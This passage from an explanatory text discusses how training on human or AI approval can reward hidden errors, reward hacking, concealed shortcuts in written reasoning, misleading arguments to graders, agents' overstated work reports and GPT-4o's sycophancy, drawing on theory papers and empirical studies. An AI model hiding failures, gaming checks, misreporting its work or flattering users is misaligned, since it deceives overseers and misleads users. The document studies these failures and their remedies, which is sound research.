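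With r = 1, the threshold is 83%. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the judge, on seeing a drivers-only log, thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried. An agent that shows its errors gets 11 when the installation succeeds and −4 when it fails, so its true return averages 3.5, which the judge estimates correctly. An agent that hides its errors gets 11 or −5, an average of 3. But the judge values its silent failures at −2 and so believes its return averages 4.5, and RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors.

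Even a judge who thinks concealment is as likely as not still trains the agent to conceal. Her suspicion lowers her rating of a silent agent, but an honest error message lowers it more. If she minded concealment more, less suspicion would be enough to stop her from rewarding it. The threshold falls to 50% at r = 5 and to 10% at r = 45.

Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the judge knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it. Believed and true returns would then agree on average, and she could give correct feedback without seeing a log. They call this assumption unrealistic, but it helps explain the example. If the agent always attempts CUDA and always hides errors, every drivers-only log conceals a failure. A judge who knew this would put h at 100%, well above the threshold, and the agent would do better to show its errors. A judge who puts h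 at 50% is wrong about the agent's policy as well as uncertain about this particular run. Occasional audits might therefore help by showing judges how often silent logs conceal failures, provided the audits kept up with changes in the agent during training.

### Paying to avoid suspicion

A judge can also be too suspicious. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing successfully. The agent should then install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1, because attempting CUDA with errors showing would average −2.5. But if the judge is 90% sure that a drivers-only log conceals a failure, she assigns that choice a value of −4.4. RLHF then selects the agent that attempts CUDA and shows every error. This agent deceives nobody, but avoiding the judge's false suspicion lowers its average return by 3.5.

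Lang and colleagues use two measures to separate this failure from the earlier one. The overestimation error is the amount by which a run's believed return exceeds its true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. They average both over a policy's runs and compare the policy that RLHF selects with the one that is truly best.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if the judge overestimates it more than it overestimates the best policy, and believes it achieves more than the best policy does. The definition does not require the agent to intend anything. A policy shows overjustification if the judge underestimates it less than it underestimates the best policy, but the policy's true return is lower. The name comes from the overjustification effect in psychology, in which people who work for an outside reward come to depend on it.

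Giving the judge better information can be a failure if it takes too much time or effort away from the task itself. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and leave 45 for planning the next steps, or spend the whole hour explaining last week's work in much more detail. The adviser would learn more from the longer explanation, but they would have no time left for planning.

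The second terminal example shows that both failures can arise from the same task. The agent has installed the programming language Python and may now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer logs only errors, so a successful installation produces the same log as not trying. A "verbose" setting logs proof of success, but also detail the judge would rather not see. Compared with stopping after Python, a successful NumPy installation adds 5 to the return and a failed one subtracts 1. Using the verbose setting reduces the return from a successful installation by r. The judge's trust t is the probability she gives to a successful installation under the default setting when the log shows nothing about NumPy.

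The believed gain from stopping is then 5t, and the believed gain from a verbose installation that succeeds with probability p is p(6 − r) − 1. Verbose logging has the higher believed gain if t is below (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, and skipping the installation does if t is above that threshold. With p = 50% and r = 1, the threshold is 30%.

| What the agent does | True gain | Believed gain at 10% trust | Believed gain at 90% trust |
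|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

RLHF produces an agent that clutters the log if the judge is distrustful, and one that skips the installation but still gets credit for it if the judge is trusting. The trusting judge loses more, 2 points compared with 0.5. No level of trust leads RLHF to the best choice, the quiet installation. Stopping always looks better to the judge because it produces the same log as a quiet success without the risk of a visible failure. Changing how the judge thinks would not help with this task, but the judge could tell a successful installation from a skipped one if the installer added a line to the log after succeeding.

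### Why one of the two failures has to appear

Lang and colleagues' main theorem applies when each sequence of events always produces the same log. They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not the best by the judge's true values, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any run, the believed return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, because one of the two errors is always zero. The same holds for averages over a whole policy:

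average believed return − average true return = average overestimation − average underestimation.

When the policy that RLHF selects replaces the truly best policy, the believed return rises because RLHF selects for it, and the true return falls because the old policy was the best available. The gap between believed and true return therefore grows, which can happen only if the judge overestimates more or underestimates less. More overestimation with a higher believed return is called deceptive inflation, while less underestimation with a lower true return is called overjustification.

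In the first CUDA case, the judge was exactly right about the agent that showed its errors, but her estimate for the agent that hid them was 1.5 too high on average. In the case with a 10% chance of success, her estimate was 5.4 too low for the best policy and exactly right for the one RLHF selected.

Because the proof is essentially bookkeeping, the theorem applies very widely. It also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. But it doesn't predict how large the damage will be, which depends on the task and the judge's beliefs. Developers also can't diagnose a policy just by checking whether judges overrate it. Lang and colleagues construct one example in which RLHF selects a bad policy that is better than it looks, and another in which it selects the best policy even though it is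 worse than it looks. They also describe an agent that can't control its luck but learns to hide bad luck and to give up some performance to show good luck.

The evidence comes from proofs and from small simulations with an artificial judge. In the CUDA task, the trained agent switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy task it did so except in four settings, where it used verbose logging although the theory predicted it would skip the installation. These results confirm the mathematics but do not show how real judges form beliefs about a silent log. The model's judge has fixed values and weighs every possibility correctly given her beliefs. Lang and colleagues call this optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also leave out judges who see everything and still misjudge it.

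The model probably makes current assistants look safer than they are, because it leaves out their ability to make false reports. Its log depends only on the state of the computer, so the agent can suppress a message but cannot write a false one. Lang and colleagues mention, without analysing it, an AI that manages someone's money and reports that the investments are growing when they are not. Marta's travel assistant was in a similar position, since it wrote the summary she rated and could leave out the reseller that kept her passport details.

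### Working backwards from the judge's beliefs

If developers knew what the judge believed when she saw each log, they could treat her choices as judgements of what she thought had happened rather than of what actually happened. They could then search for the values that would explain her choices given those beliefs.

Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs determine the true return only up to a constant, which is harmless, and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of all changes to the return function that would leave the believed return of every log the same. Because the return is a sum of rewards for individual states, a change counts only if it could come from changing those rewards. In their notation, the ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, where B turns returns into believed returns and Γ turns rewards into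 returns.

In the NumPy task, the judge's choices fully determine her values, because the only change to those values that would leave her choices the same is one that no assignment of rewards to states could produce.

In the CUDA task, however, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the judge's choices reveal only the average value of those two outcomes, weighted by her belief about how likely each is. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely, and both are in fact worth 11. Her choices would be the same if a success with errors suppressed were worth 111 and a success with errors showing were worth −89, because the average would still be 11. An agent trained on the second pair of values would always suppress errors. More comparisons would not rule out that pair, because no comparison between logs depends on the difference between the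 two values.

Lang and colleagues tested the approach on the two tasks by giving the learning system the judge's exact beliefs.

| Task and chance of success | Judge's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the belief | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs, errors shown |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs, errors shown | Stops after drivers | Stops after drivers |
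| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops after Python | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Uses verbose logging | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Modelling the judge's beliefs corrected the agent in three of the four cases, but it did not correct the more worrying agent, the one that hides its errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three corrections, in the CUDA task with a 10% chance of success, to luck, because some ambiguity remained there too. In another of their examples, some of the values that fit the judge's choices would produce an agent even worse than the one ordinary RLHF selects. So the method needs a further rule for choosing among the values that fit, or for acting cautiously when they conflict.

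Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumptions about the judge's beliefs lead to only small errors in the estimates of her values. It is much less clear how to get even roughly correct assumptions, since beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a probability for every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features they care about, such as whether the software works.

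They also suggest ways to give the judge more information. Developers could pay for a complete inspection of some runs and combine those judgements with cheaper ones based on logs. An inspector can see which command the agent used, so this would settle the question that the CUDA comparisons leave open. Alternatively, the judge could question the AI about what the log leaves out, but that would require a way to get truthful answers about what the AI knows. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, and it was unsolved when Lang and colleagues wrote.

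### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Language models that reason in writing before they answer give developers an extra view of this kind. A model that is about to take a shortcut that satisfies a test without doing the task often writes this down first. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Dragan had also advised the project behind *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

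Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements in a passage that Cheng (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, the model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in its reasoning. Solution features that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common over the same period. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

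The 61% drop can easily mislead because it measures hacking-related language, not the number of shortcuts. If the 26% rise fairly measures how many more shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. The other 80 would still have left some trace in the reasoning, so a careful reader could have caught most of them. But a developer who tracked only the hacking-related language would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown.

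Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that penalising the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the model to stop mentioning them. One small run and one comparison are limited evidence for the size of the effect, but its direction is what the CUDA example would predict. As with an honest error message, training discourages an honest mention of a shortcut if it earns the model less reward than saying nothing.

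*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes a similar argument about agents that earn rewards for completing a task and lose them when an imperfect monitor catches a safety violation. If violations still increase expected reward after penalties, reward training can favour them, and more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor.

OpenAI's repair added white lines, a cue for the judges that the robot hand could not redraw. Google's repair relied on the model's written reasoning, which training can change as readily as the answer. This reasoning was good evidence at the start of Google's run, when the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, but became less reliable once a penalty depended on it. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

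## The disputed experiment on misled graders

Lang and colleagues left out judges who have all the facts and still misjudge them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, put real people in roughly that position. They reported that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model right more often. The International Conference on Learning Representations published the paper in 2025, and a year later its blog track published a critique by three researchers who had found serious faults in the training code. The critics doubted that ordinary RLHF would have produced the model the graders saw, though they did not challenge the graders' verdicts.

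### Three minutes per story

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Each passage is about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and takes roughly 15 minutes to read. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The correct answer was the one that three to five people had settled on without a time limit. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

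The graders worked under time limits. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the story on the screen beside the model's argument. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell graders whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The graders' verdicts are recorded approval, while the untimed answers come close to considered approval, at least on the narrow question of whether an answer is right.

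These graders took no part in training, which used three cheaper substitutes. For the stories, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on comparisons from the public website ChatbotArena, and a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories. For the programs, they wrote a rule that gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that graders typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. The rule's correlation with graders was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between graders.

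In all three set-ups, approval rose but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Graders' error rate | Wrong outputs that graders approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
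| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Random guessing would have been wrong about half the stories. The graders did only slightly better than that at first, and they did worse after the AI was trained with the task-specific reward model.

Graders used the full three minutes on stories written both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so carelessness does not explain the rise in errors. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of graders, depending on the set-up, so the result did not come from a few gullible people either.

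The model already invented evidence before RLHF, but that evidence was often irrelevant or contradicted its own answer. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its false quotations supported its answer. Its programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so graders relied on their own simple tests. In one example, a wrong program written after RLHF passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was laid out clearly enough for graders to find the error.

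Wen and colleagues stressed that nobody had intended the model to mislead its graders. In earlier studies, researchers had told a model to deceive, trained it to misbehave on a hidden trigger, or built rewards that were meant to be gamed. Wen and colleagues wrote that their own rewards, data and prompts were innocuous, and named the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

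They ran one more comparison and rewarded the model for true correctness. Correctness improved, and graders' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than training itself, made the model misleading.

### Stories cut to a page

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), originally meant to build on the experiment. When they reran the code for the stories with the general reward model, reward again rose without accuracy rising. But they also noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

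They traced this to a setting that cut every story off after 482 tokens, or about a page. Chandna and colleagues then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer its question. By this estimate, 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories did not. If that is right, a model that answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed on the others would score only about 57%.

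The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could not distinguish an invented quotation from a real one. Training therefore had much more opportunity to reward the model for sounding right than for being right.

Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. The original model, Llama 2, could not take in that much text, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the new model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had ended at about 50% in the original experiment. The reward also rose, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

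Several things had changed at once, so they ran an ablation, a test that removes one change to isolate its effect. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the story produced most of the improvement. But the reward hacking did not come back, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. The researchers did not test which. They still write in their summary that the hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text, which their ablation does not support.

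The critics counted a run as reward hacking only if the reward rose while accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues had made a weaker claim, that approval rises while correctness hardly changes. A run in which the reward rises and accuracy stays near chance could fit that claim without meeting the critics' definition.

The critics had a small computing budget, and each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days. They did not repeat the human study, retrain with the task-specific reward model or rerun the programming training. They did inspect the code for the programming experiment, which cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Even so, Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result.

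### What is left of the result

Wen's team answered that the limited information was part of the design. They had used a reward model without the article to imitate a person too hurried to check a long text. They added that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. Chandna and colleagues published this reply in the LessWrong version of their critique. In the reply, Wen's team called the study a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study the consequences. They stood by the word "unintended" because they never prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people, but they granted that intention is a matter of degree.

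The reply is convincing about intention but much less convincing about realism. A hurried reader can still look up a quotation, as the study's own graders could. The people whose judgements the task-specific reward model was based on were also told to do their best, with no time limit. The paper presents its method as standard RLHF, not as a model organism. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without a story, but it also omits the story from the main model's inputs, even though that model received a shortened one. Readers therefore could not have worked out the design from the table.

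The critique does not invalidate the human data, because graders judged what the trained model wrote, and a fault in its training cannot change whether they were misled. Their verdicts show that a model can learn from a judge who lacks the facts to write arguments that also work on people who have the facts on their screens. This result was not guaranteed, because people often easily spot tricks that fool a reward model.

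The rise of about 24 points in approval of wrong answers is no longer a good estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. In the repaired experiment, the model could earn more reward by answering correctly, and it learned to do so more often. But that experiment covered only one task and one reward model. The model still answered 28% of the questions incorrectly, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers were.

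The dispute has weakened the programming result less, though that result depends on only ten graders. It also concerns training on weak automatic tests more than RLHF, because the reward was a fixed rule about two tests and no human rated anything during training. Other evidence does implicate training for approval. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant that did not know whether a product had the feature a customer wanted. The assistant claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF for user satisfaction and in 84.5% afterwards.

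### Reports of work that nobody did

The models in these experiments were small, and a grader could at least compare each argument with the story. By 2026, people were giving AI agents tasks that lasted hours and reading only the agent's own report at the end. In April, Ryan Greenblatt described his experience of this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often unsupervised on very hard tasks. He found that they oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

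In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The agent's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the agent said it had not.

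Greenblatt often had a second AI review the work, and after reading the write-ups, the reviewer sometimes believed the agent had achieved more than it had. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs in which the agent cheated could achieve less and still look better, so a reviewer's score was sometimes a poor guide to progress. Greenblatt had not seen the models tell direct and obviously deliberate lies. He suspected that training had rewarded them for appearing to succeed on tasks that are hard to grade.

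This is testimony from one expert user, with no count of how many reports were accurate and no comparison group. It is good evidence that such failures occur and what form they take, but not of how common they are. Greenblatt points out that his unusually hard tasks probably make the problem more frequent or more visible. He also thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as his were for the models he used.

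Two later studies measured the problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve newer models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report what they had covered. All the files fitted within each model's reading limit. The researchers checked the log of each run and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

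By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review (52.8%) or did not mention the unread files (27.5%). The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, all designed to demand thorough reading, so these rates should not be applied to agents' work in general.

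Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined real programming sessions. Of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. This category is broader than deception and includes plain mistakes, such as a miscounted list. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Users needed a median of three further messages to settle a challenged claim.

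Some measurements also support Greenblatt's account of his trouble with AI reviewers. Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of success with the state of the software afterwards. On one set of tasks, agents that explicitly announce when they have finished claimed success in 76% of their failures. AI judges took confident wording or a long series of actions as evidence that the agent had completed the task. Contrary to Greenblatt's impression, false claims of success were more common on easier tasks.

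None of these studies shows that training on approval caused the false reports. Smyth and colleagues cite the experiment by Wen's team as a possible explanation, but say that testing it was beyond their scope. They also offer an explanation that does not require a misled judge. The training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. In that case, training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks.

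The most direct evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, and 94% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

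Checking an agent's reports against records of its actions works better than trusting them. Yang and colleagues built a detector that extracts each claim from a report and looks for support in the agent's action log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The researchers suggest that such checks could also inform training, but they tested the detector only on reports from agents that had not been trained against it. Greenblatt found that his checks worked less well once his system used them to decide what the agents should do next.

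## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

The agents' false reports misled people who had not watched the work, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice can read the whole answer before rating it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on such ratings. The updated model flattered people and encouraged whatever they already felt or wanted to do.

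### From launch to rollback

OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates on several reward signals. Some reflect whether answers are correct or safe, others whether users like them, and the weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the finished model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

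Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which compares how users respond to the old and new versions, those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

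The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

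OpenAI first explained the cause in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May is more guarded, with an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have played a part. OpenAI also wrote there that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not report a training run that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from that signal. The A/B test is also hard to interpret, because people may have liked other things about the update.

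OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. This is sensible because the testers had spent a lot of time with the model and knew how it was supposed to behave, so their unease was probably closer to considered approval than a user's click was. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some updates early and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A long-term measure could catch advice that people come to regret. But Hibbard had also chosen long-term satisfaction as a goal, and he later concluded that an AI could achieve it by changing people.

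### How a small preference for agreement grows

Shapira and colleagues explain how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. They define sycophancy narrowly as agreeing with a false claim that the user has stated or implied. As with Marta's stock tour, training weights each answer by e^(βr), so agreement becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with that weight.

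Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. 40% of the starting model's answers agree with this belief and 60% correct it. The reward model scores every agreeing answer 1.0 and every correction 0.5.

| β | Weight on agreeing answers | Weight on corrections | Share that agree after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 64% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 7.4 | 83% |

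At β = 2, for example, the agreeing answers have a weight of 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 and the corrections have 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63, so agreement makes up 2.96 out of 4.59, or 64%. If corrections scored 1.0 and agreement 0.5, the same process would reduce sycophancy, and the share of agreeing answers would fall to 20% at β = 2 and 8% at β = 4.

The calculation also shows how a change in the mix of signals could have made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each signal, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 1 point higher than corrections. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, corrections score 0.2 higher overall, and training at β = 4 cuts agreement from 40% to 23%. If it makes up 40%, agreement scores 0.1 higher overall, and the same training raises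 it to 50%. The primary signal favors corrections by the same amount in both cases, but in the second it has too little weight to offset the thumbs signal.

### What judges reward

In the muscle example, the Bradley–Terry formula would give the reward gap of 0.5 if judges chose the agreeing answer over the correction 62% of the time. Real answers vary, so Shapira and colleagues measure bias by taking the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that judges pick the agreeing answer, and averaging over all pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction. If the reward model can fit the judges' choices exactly, this mean equals the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for corrections. If it fits them roughly, agreeing answers are guaranteed a higher average reward only when the bias is large compared with the error.

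A simple count of wins can be misleading. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so blatantly wrong that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, yet their average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections. Very gentle training would slightly reduce agreement, but at β = 1 agreement would rise from 40% to 47%, because training almost eliminates the blatant answers and favours the plausible ones. Judges who firmly reject crude sycophancy can therefore still train a model to be sycophantic in subtler ways.

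The bias is toward whatever view the user holds, so a set of comparisons with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users could still teach a model that agreement is good. Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges may find agreement kinder, or may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. They have not tested this conjecture, but it would apply directly to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which users give to answers to their own questions.

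*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already looked for such a bias in real comparisons. It used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses in terms of 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each response was, and then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. Truthful responses also had an advantage. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

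They also wrote prompts about 266 common misconceptions to test the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer supporting the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. The supporting answers were hard to beat because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the supporting answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Paid judges also tended to prefer explained corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

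Those judges did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. When they chose the wrong answer, it had probably fooled them. A ChatGPT user who rates praise for their own business plan also wants the plan to be good, which gives them another reason to click thumbs-up.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta re-examined this evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They argue that earlier studies often counted all agreement as sycophancy, even though a model should agree with a user who is right. They sorted comparisons from three datasets by whether the user's claim was valid, then measured how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

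| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The two responses were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement was for agreeing with claims that deserved it. Both findings weaken the idea that people simply reward flattery. But the Chatbot Arena result is worrying because its judges are members of the public rating answers in ordinary use, much as ChatGPT users do. The result also fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle whether the conjecture is right, and HH-RLHF has the larger bias overall.

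Replacing human judges with AI judges does not automatically solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. They deliberately picked values likely to favour sycophancy. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with playing them down.

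### Testing the theory and correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts what optimisation does. They used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?". A language model answered each prompt 64 times under instructions to agree and 64 times under instructions to be accurate, and public reward models scored all the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

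The researchers then had a different model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model trained with full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

This is good evidence for the link between reward and behaviour. The experiments began with finished reward models, so they did not test whether judges' bias had produced the reward gaps. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may also reflect style, since a model told to support the user probably writes in a more encouraging tone.

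Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. For a single prompt, the right size is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)},

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over its corrections. In the muscle example this gives λ = 0.5 at every β. Both kinds of answer then score 0.5, and agreement stays at 40% however hard training pushes.

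Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible while keeping the model no more sycophantic than it was at the start. For example, any two answers that correct the user keep the same relative probabilities as under ordinary RLHF, so training can still favour the clearer one. But the penalty only prevents an increase in sycophancy, so it would not reduce the 40% of answers that were sycophantic before training.

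Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation. Developers could use one value for all prompts, but that would only guarantee that sycophancy does not rise on average. They would also need to know which claims are false and have a reliable way to detect agreement. This is hard because an answer can endorse a claim by leaving things out, and a model trained against a detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

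### Pushing a learned reward too far

Even if judges had no bias, a reward model would predict their choices imperfectly, and optimising hard against it could exploit its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, they replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimised a language model against the proxies, and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

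The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

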